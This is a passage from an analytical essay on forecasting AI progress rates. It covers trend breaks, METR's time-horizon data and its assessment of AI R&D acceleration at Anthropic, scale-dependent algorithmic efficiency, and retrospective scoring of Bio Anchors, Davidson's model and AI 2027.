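| 8 old quarters, 4 new, noise 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 8 old quarters, 1 new, noise 1.6 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In both cases, averaging the windows comes close to the better of the two simple choices. That makes averaging a good option for someone who isn't sure whether a break has happened.

Looking for the break date in the same data creates another difficulty. Random noise always bends a series somewhere, so anyone who picks the sharpest bend will find a large difference between the two sides. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the correction, which is that after such a search the difference has to be roughly three standard errors, instead of two, to count as evidence of a real change.

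### Why a longer record does not help

A longer record brings the estimate closer to the truth when the rate is stable, but can take it further away when the rate has changed. If the forecaster in the first case had 40 quarters from before the change instead of eight, the error of the full average would rise from 0.64 to 0.83. As more old quarters were added, the error would approach 0.9, the size of the change.

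When the underlying rate drifts, every past reading is out of date, and the oldest are the most out of date. Suppose the rate rises by 0.1 each quarter, again with noise of 0.8, and the forecaster wants next quarter's rate. A plain average is most accurate when it covers the last five quarters, and it gets steadily less accurate as more are added. Fitting a straight line to the rates and extending it gives a forecast that improves with more quarters.

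| Quarters used | Error of a plain average | Error of a fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 1.26 | 0.34 |

The longer record becomes valuable once the forecaster models the change in the rate, provided that change is linear. With little data, the plain average is safer, even though the rate isn't constant.

Simple averages work less well under feedback than after a break, because even the most recent measured rate is too low. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.3, the first five doublings of software efficiency took 4.5 months on average and the fifth took 3.2, but the sixth would take 2.7. No averaging window gives 2.7 months, so the forecaster needs the equation, and therefore an estimate of *r*.

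After a break in the trend, forecasters can still use the old data to estimate how noisy the measurements are, which sets the spread within the trend scenario. If the record is long enough, they can also estimate how often the rate changes, which helps set the weight on the other scenarios.

### A hint from six models

METR's time horizon shows how little evidence there can be for a real break while it is still recent. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3× a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later revision, METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported that faster rate, so a forecaster had good reason not to rely on it alone.

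The hint turned out to be right. In 2026 METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, and then estimated much faster progress. The forum post puts the new pace at 10× a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's doubling time of 131 days, used earlier for the recent pace, is 4.3 months. Both are within the range implied by the six models.

Ignoring the hint led to a large underestimate. The best model in METR's first report, from early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to 3.3 hours a year later, and doubling every four months to eight hours. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours.

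The estimate of the new rate depends on when the new period is taken to begin. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus a year later. The horizon doubled every 4.5 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, but every 3.0 months if measured from Claude 3 Opus. These two-point calculations are crude, but they show the danger of starting the new period at the end of a year without growth. That year then counts only towards the old rate, which makes the old rate look slower and the new one faster.

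Other series help check whether a break is real. Epoch AI found an acceleration in its own capability index in 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's series from October of that year. An acceleration of 40% would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The estimated size of the break has therefore grown as more models have come out, but the newer estimates still show a break.

But not every measure sped up. Epoch AI compared four capability measures and found that a single straight line best fit the index it built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the difference. A break in one capability measure is only moderate evidence of a break in another, so a forecaster who needs the pace of real research work should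 be cautious about assuming that a break in coding tests applies there too.

Some accelerations are also temporary. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027 because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Developers could expand this quickly only while it used a small share of their computing budget. The argument is sound if nothing else speeds up in the meantime.

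In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR describes these capabilities as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. By the rule above, noisier measurements strengthen the case for keeping some older data, even when a forecaster is confident that the old rate no longer applies.

### METR's study of Anthropic

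The most detailed evidence of a recent change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would stop it. Anthropic gave them data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing power, as well as test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

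The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range makes sense because the interval around 1.9 covers only statistical error in the index, not the chance that the index is a poor measure of progress.

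The estimate relies heavily on the newest models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7× when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and kept the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make this argument hard to defend. A single jump would raise capability without changing the growth rate, so it would justify a much smaller change to a forecast.

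METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still grew, though, and accounts for part of the progress both before and after October 2025. For forecasters who model compute and algorithms separately, this means that the progress not due to compute accelerated by more than the total. If the old pace is set to 1 and compute supplied half of it, compute still contributes 0.5 to the new pace of 1.9, so everything else must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, a 2.8× acceleration.

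The difference is large enough to change scenario weights. In the invented example from earlier sections, the fast scenario started with a weight of 0.30. A reading of 1.9, with METR's statistical error, raises this to about 0.50. But that example concerned algorithmic efficiency, for which the right reading would be 2.8, raising the weight to about 0.88 instead. Both weights assume that one company is typical of the field and that the index has no flaws, so they are upper limits more than recommendations.

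The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess as about 80%. It adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI adds about 0.7 to the old pace of 1, and the other causes add about 0.2.

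Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into answering, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

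Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic was entitled to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave the reason that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. That judgement deserves some trust, because METR at first thought a large acceleration unlikely. It had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent one unless other inputs grew remarkably fast.

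### What the ratio is measured against

A ratio of 1.9 can result from fast current growth or from unusually slow growth in the earlier period. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than its rate in those years, the acceleration falls from 1.9× to about 1.5×.

The choice of baseline matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. This is stricter than comparing it with an average period. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says only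 that it may do so imminently.

The baseline matters less for next year's forecast if the forecaster extends the current slope, because that slope is the same whether the earlier years were slow or normal. The baseline becomes important when someone applies the 1.9× to another series, such as Epoch's 14 points a year for the whole frontier, or uses it to judge how much AI has helped.

METR names two other reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The first is that causes other than AI may deserve more weight, which would affect the forecast mainly by making the extra speed less likely to grow. The second is that the index favours tasks that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence on this second point from real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could do at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than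 extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam's data come from a different company and use a different measure, so both findings can be correct. Together they support a higher rate for checkable tasks than for research as a whole.

METR's estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in the latest data, more automation could add to the acceleration, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

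### Telling a break from feedback

The cause of the acceleration determines what a forecaster should expect next. If a one-off improvement raised the pace to 1.9, 1.9 is the best guess for next year. If AI raised it by helping with research, the pace should keep rising as the AI improves, unless the growing difficulty of finding good ideas cancels the effect.

A year of quarterly data can hardly distinguish a steady pace from a rising one. The average would be 1.9 whether the true pace was 1.9 in every quarter or climbed from 1.3 to 1.7, 2.1 and 2.5. With quarterly noise of 0.8, the standard error of the slope across four quarters is about 0.36, so a true climb of 0.4 a quarter is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. But if each pattern continues for another year, that year's average pace will be 1.9 in the steady case and 3.5 in the rising one.

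The curve alone cannot distinguish the two patterns, so forecasters also need evidence about causes. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power (for training or experiments) that would stop further progress over the following twelve months. It also said that its view had changed several times as it learned more and that it was not confident in the result. Since Anthropic redacted much of the supporting analysis, a cautious forecaster would keep both patterns as separate scenarios, give each substantial weight, and avoid settling on a rate halfway between them.

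### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

A change in one growth rate can also change another. Some new algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The measured growth in algorithmic efficiency therefore depends partly on how fast training compute has been growing, and if compute growth slowed, measured efficiency growth would slow too.

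Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 0.32 orders of magnitude a year, of which only 0.04 came from innovations that help equally at every scale. As an extreme case, suppose the other 0.28 is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Compute for notable models was growing about 4.1× a year. If that slows to 2× a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the scale-dependent part falls to 0.14 and algorithmic efficiency growth falls from 2.1× to 1.5× a year.

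Effective compute would then grow about 3.0× a year. A forecaster who lowered the compute rate but kept efficiency at 2.1× would get 4.2×, and after five years the forecast would be about five times too high. Algorithmic progress would slow further because testing new ideas also requires computing power.

The same reasoning suggests that estimates of *r* based on past efficiency gains may be too high. A software intelligence explosion takes place on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so if those gains came partly from growing training runs, they overstate what research alone can achieve.

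Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. He illustrates the problem with hypothetical figures for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. The design might save a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Someone who measured the saving only after training runs had grown that much would credit algorithms with a gain that came mostly from the added compute.

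Davidson guesses that AI companies instead measure efficiency gains by comparing each new model with the algorithms they used shortly before. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records an efficiency gain of 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it would need to train a model with the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 amount. If matching that smaller model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

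How much that correction matters depends on how close *r* is to 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5× is about 24% less than one of 3.3×, so *r* would also fall by about 24%. An estimate of 1.07, the central value of Tadepalli's efficiency returns, would drop to 0.81, while an estimate of 2 would stay well above 1. These are Davidson's illustrative numbers, but they show that a yearly comparison could be misleading when *r* is close to 1.

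Davidson argues more convincingly that companies probably make such comparisons every few months. Compute grows less between measurements, and both sides of each comparison include the older innovations, so their increasing benefits cancel out. If gains arrive evenly through the year and grow smoothly with scale, quarterly comparisons reduce the overstatement in his example from 33% to about 7% a year. The estimate of 1.07 would then fall only to about 1.00.

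This defence doesn't justify estimates that compare today's models with designs from a decade ago. But the part of those gains that is independent of scale, 9% a year in the work by Gundlach and colleagues, underestimates progress at a modern laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The laboratory already works at very large scale, so it gets the full benefit of a new design at that scale straight away. The relevant figure is the gain from new algorithms at today's compute. Companies could calculate this figure but have not published it, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

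The efficiency rate should differ between scenarios. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, the historical rate needs no correction, because it already includes the gains that came from increasing scale. A scenario in which chip supply stalls needs a lower rate. A scenario in which AI does all the research on fixed hardware needs the rate of gain at fixed compute, multiplied by a factor for the extra research.

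## How forecasts of AI progress rates have turned out

A forecaster who divides a distance by a rate to get a date can make two mistakes that cancel out. For example, 10 orders of magnitude of effective compute at half an order a year take 20 years, and so do 20 orders at one a year. It is too early to check the dates in the best-known forecasts of advanced AI, but some of the growth rates behind them can be checked because they cover years that have already passed.

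### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 was the leading AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the world, and then how soon developers could afford it. The first estimate was mostly judgement, because she averaged five guesses, several based on the human brain, using weights she chose herself. For the second, she relied more on history, projecting past growth in spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date for such AI was in the early 2050s.

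In February 2026, Scott Alexander asked what had gone wrong in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He used a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared the rates Cotra had assumed with Epoch AI's later figures. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. She left out the lengthening of training runs, but this mattered less than her large error on algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to grow about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0×. Over five years, her rate compounds to a 3.7× gain and Epoch AI's to 243×.

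Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. The table shows the records she considered, converted into yearly multiples.

| Basis | Time for the computation needed to halve | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 program (2012–2019) | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Mixed integer programming, a type of planning problem (1996–2017) | 13 months | 1.9× |
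| Six areas of computing, from a 2013 study | 13 to 36 months | 1.3× to 1.9× |
| Rate Cotra assumed | about 32 months | 1.3× |
| Epoch AI's later figure | about 8 months | 3.0× |

She chose a rate at the slow end of these records because the records covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to be a by-product of other work. These arguments were reasonable, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Choosing the slow end accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3.0× on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% comes from the reference class, because even the fastest record in the table is well below 3×.

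The review on Astral Codex Ten attributes the slow recorded progress to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and efficiency improves faster on tasks near the limit of what AI can do. This fits the earlier finding that the measured rate for image classification depends heavily on the accuracy a researcher holds fixed.

A wrong growth rate for one input can shift a forecast's date by years. In Crox's comparison, physical training compute grows 3.6× a year. With Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow 4.7× a year and take 15 years to rise by ten orders of magnitude. With Epoch AI's rate, it would grow 10.7× a year and take just under ten years.

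The 3.0× figure is an estimate, but most of the alternatives lead to the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues' interval for text prediction starts at 1.8×, and among the central estimates collected earlier, only the one for the scale-independent part of the gains, 1.09×, is below 1.3×.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's model kept much of Cotra's framework and added AI that helps with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Like Cotra, he set the rate for software at about 1.3× a year, which was too low. Most of the historical evidence pointed to a faster rate, and the true rate was higher still.

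The starting settings of his interactive model were even slower than this suggests, with effective compute growing only about 2.5× a year, compared with 11× or 12× in Epoch AI's figures. That growth includes algorithmic progress. Physical compute alone grew about 2× a year, so the settings were also too low on hardware and spending.

Crox reran the model to find out how much these errors mattered. In the original central run, AI could do all economic tasks by about 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved that date to late 2034. Keeping the old growth rates but lowering the effective compute needed for full automation moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028.

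The second change weakens the case for attributing the error to algorithmic progress alone. Crox cut the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude because he estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That 2.5% is a guess, and nobody can check the requirement until AI meets it. Even so, misjudging the requirement may have caused as much of the error in the forecast date as misjudging the rate of progress.

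### How AI 2027 set its multipliers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In one version, AI takes over coding at the leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December. The group set the date for coding partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend, but relied much more on judgement for what followed.

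Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, gave each stage a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that, when the company is not adding much computing power, one week of algorithmic progress with AI's help equals five weeks without it. They also estimated how long people working without AI on fixed hardware would need to get from each stage to the next.

| Stage | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next stage: median | 80% interval |
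|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a separate 15% chance of no delay | 1.5 to 10 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The forecasters estimated the first multiplier by breaking research into parts. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster, but that people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next. They combined guesses about these bottlenecks into an overall speed-up of 5. For the multiplier of 25, they used three methods and relied most on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

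A simulation then raised the multiplier gradually between stages. If it grows by a constant percentage with each unit of progress, four years of human-only work takes

(4/5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got a median of 0.3 years, which includes the chance of no delay. The accuracy of this result depends on two guesses, the amount of work and the speed-up. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

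The dates in the story were not the group's median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. His probabilities are therefore a better basis for scoring the forecast than the story's dates.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that in the AI Futures Project's early grading of its own forecast, overall progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace, but the speed-up from AI had reached only 17% of its predicted value. The overall figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The AI Futures Project replied that it had set the starting speed-up for early 2025 too high because a METR study of how AI affects programmers had not yet come out. Part of the shortfall therefore came from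 overestimating the starting speed-up rather than its growth.

### The December 2025 model

The group's next version, the AI Futures Model, calculates the speed-up instead of assigning one to each stage. As AI becomes more capable, it does a growing share of the coding and improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour, research taste and computing power for experiments together determine how fast software improves, and better software makes AI more capable again. The speed-up is the resulting pace divided by the pace without AI. Some inputs come from data, such as past growth in computing power and METR's time horizons, and the group set the rest by intuition.

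In this model, full automation of coding came three to five years later than in the AI 2027 model, mainly because partial automation sped up research less. The model was more detailed and better tested than its predecessor, but the following year's evidence went against it on this point.

Critics had concentrated on a different input, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier. The pseudonymous critic titotal had gone through the code of the AI 2027 timelines model, and one of titotal's readers noted that this input still mattered in the new model. METR (2026) also warned that the model was highly sensitive to this input and that there was little data to set it. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. All future doublings then fit into five years if each takes 10% less time than the last, or ten years if each takes 5% less. A few years of noisy data are not enough to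 tell a 5% change from a 10% one.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of the criticisms had helped it build the new version. In August 2026 it also reduced its reliance on time horizons, preferring to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was then 2×, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at about 20×. For the part above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of mid-2028. That was also his median in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), down from late 2029 three months earlier.

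### The November 2026 revision

The group could then compare the model with a measurement from METR's report on Anthropic. METR's estimates imply that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this speed-up with the forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of them, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7× by November 2026 below 4%. They also estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

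This 1.7× covers all progress, including the part that comes from more training compute, so it is not quite a progress multiplier in the AI 2027 sense. If compute supplied half of the old pace, AI's help now makes algorithmic progress about twice as fast. The comparable figure for a superhuman coder in AI 2027 is 5×.

All the contributors now expect superhuman AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Several calculations support the new date. The contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

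| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of how much research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7× | February 2027 |

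The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from Anthropic over roughly the same months. If METR has misjudged the acceleration at Anthropic, several rows are wrong for the same reason. The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which is a reason to expect earlier dates than they give.

### Filtering simulated paths

The last row comes from a procedure that can update almost any simulation. A forecaster draws a set of inputs from their ranges, simulates AI progress, and records the speed-up in November 2026 and the arrival date. After thousands of repetitions, the forecaster discards every path that doesn't match the observed speed-up and takes the median arrival date of the rest. This is a crude form of Bayes' rule, in which each path counts as either matching the evidence or not.

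The surviving paths can also show why a forecast changed. Lifland and colleagues found that in the typical surviving path, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is one reason the filtered date is earlier than the dates from simple extrapolation. When they added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, the dates became later because this condition favoured paths with slower growth than most of those that survived the first.

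Filtering works badly when few paths survive. If 4% of 10,000 paths reach 1.7×, there are 400 left. A narrow band around 1.7× and a second condition might reduce these to 40. The standard error of a share *q* estimated from *k* surviving paths is

√(q(1 − q)/k).

For a probability near one half, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 400 surviving paths, 8 points with 40, and 25 points with 4. If no paths survive, the method gives no forecast.

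More simulation runs reduce this noise but do not fix a second problem. The surviving runs come from the far edge of the input ranges, where a forecaster who chose the ranges by intuition has probably thought least about the exact probabilities. They also use the same equations that made the observation look unlikely. Suppose a forecaster had 90% confidence in a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and thinks the chance would have been 30% if the model was wrong. The forecaster's confidence in the model should then fall to about 55%. Filtering skips this step, so it gives the right answer only if the model is correct.

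Lifland and colleagues considered where the model had gone wrong, including its inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Until someone finds the cause, it is sensible to give the filtered date less weight than its precision suggests. If no paths survive the filter, a forecaster has to widen the input ranges or change the equations, and should have a reason for the change beyond the need to match one number.

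A strict filter also treats the observation as exact, but METR's range of 1.3× to 3× for the total acceleration implies an AI-driven speed-up between about 1.2× and 2.6× if AI accounts for 80% of the increase. In an invented example, a model gives an 80% chance to a speed-up near 1.2×, 16% to one near 1.4× and 4% to one near 1.7×. A reading of 1.7× is half as likely if the true speed-up is 1.4× as if it is 1.7×, and a fifth as likely if it is 1.2×. Updating on that reading changes the probabilities to 57%, 29% and 14% respectively, whereas a strict filter would assign 100% to 1.7×. Weighting each path by how well it explains the reading avoids this mistake and keeps more paths in use.

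### Objections to the revision

The uncertainty in METR's report carries over to the revision. METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought the report was "missing too much", and says that Cotra, who is far more worried, also wants much more concrete evidence.

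thezvi thinks the group was right to shorten its timelines but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility, when past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration move the date a lot. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× when it released Claude Opus 5.5. The group's August forecast came before that estimate, so this particular evidence does not count against it.

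Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to AI 2027 and draws on data from OpenAI and Google. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so his argument is mainly a reason not to apply the 1.7× figure to the whole field.

A forecaster who accepts the 1.7× still has to decide what it implies about later progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The recent gains show that more capable AI provides much more research labour than he had thought. They also rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block even a twofold speed-up, but not the possibility that a shortage will start to matter later, which he always considered more plausible. A high rate in 2026 therefore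 supports the revised date for superhuman researchers better than the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 that AI 2027 assigned to later stages.

### Scoring a distribution of rates

The log score is a better test of a forecast than whether it was "too slow", because it also accounts for how confident the forecaster was. It is the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the growth that occurred, so higher scores are better. The table shows three invented forecasts of growth in algorithmic efficiency, scored using natural logarithms. Each forecast is a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a median of 1.3× a year.

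| Standard deviation | 90% interval | Score if growth is 1.3× | Score if growth is 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89× to 1.9× | 1.38 | −5.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.42× to 4.1× | 0.29 | −0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.03× to 57× | −0.92 | −0.98 |

The narrow forecast scores best if its median is right, but far worse than the others if growth turns out to be 3×. The widest forecast never scores very badly or well, so forecasters cannot improve their scores simply by being vague. The scores are comparable only if all the forecasts use the same quantity and units, because a density per order of magnitude differs from a density per doubling.

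For a yes-or-no event, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When a speed-up of at least 1.7× happens, a forecaster who gave it 4% scores −3.2, and one who gave it 20% scores −1.6. This is a poor result for the AI Futures Model, but even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, events given a 4% chance happen once in 25 times on average.

Measurement error complicates both calculations. If the outcome is an estimate, a scorer should first widen every forecast by the error in that estimate. Otherwise a narrow forecast may lose points because of a bad measurement. Conditional forecasts also can't be scored if their condition isn't met. For example, if AI companies agree to slow down in 2027, nobody will learn whether the group's forecast of progress without a slowdown was right.

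The log score mixes accuracy and confidence, so it helps to check the coverage of intervals as well. About 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome, but testing this takes many forecasts. A forecaster whose true coverage is 60% still has a one-in-three chance that at least four out of five intervals will contain the outcome. The test becomes useful with 25 independent forecasts, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get 19 or fewer successes only 3% of the time, while a forecaster with true coverage of 70% would do so about 81% of the time.

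### Why there is no ranking of methods yet

The 25 published forecasts are far from independent. Davidson built on Cotra's model, the AI Futures Project drew on both, and the same investment boom has affected every measurement since. If the errors of four such forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, the four provide about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasts, according to the formula for overlapping series.

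These forecasts are also hard to sort into historical, scenario-based and combined types. Cotra and Davidson took rates from historical records and lowered them by judgement. AI 2027 extended a historical trend up to the superhuman coder and relied mostly on judgement after that. The later AI Futures Model mixes data and intuition throughout. When one of these forecasts is wrong, the error could come from the records, the adjustment or the equations, or from two of these at once, as with Cotra's rate for algorithms.

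Forecast errors have also gone in both directions. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median forecaster expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to rise from 72% to 88%, but it reached 81%. The same group underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cyberattack skills. Whether forecasters appear too bullish or too cautious therefore depends on which benchmark is examined.

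A fair comparison would require forecasters to regularly publish three distributions for the same quantity over the same period, one based on history, one based on scenarios and one combining the two. Results would still come slowly, because consecutive quarterly forecasts of the following year's growth overlap by nine months. Five years of these forecasts would contain only about five separate outcomes.

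Testing a forecasting method on past data is faster than waiting for new forecasts to resolve. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities, it scored each candidate curve by how well the curve predicted data left out of the fit. This kind of test can rank fixed rules for extending a trend, but it works much less well for scenarios, because anyone writing a scenario for 2024 today already knows that reasoning models arrived that year.
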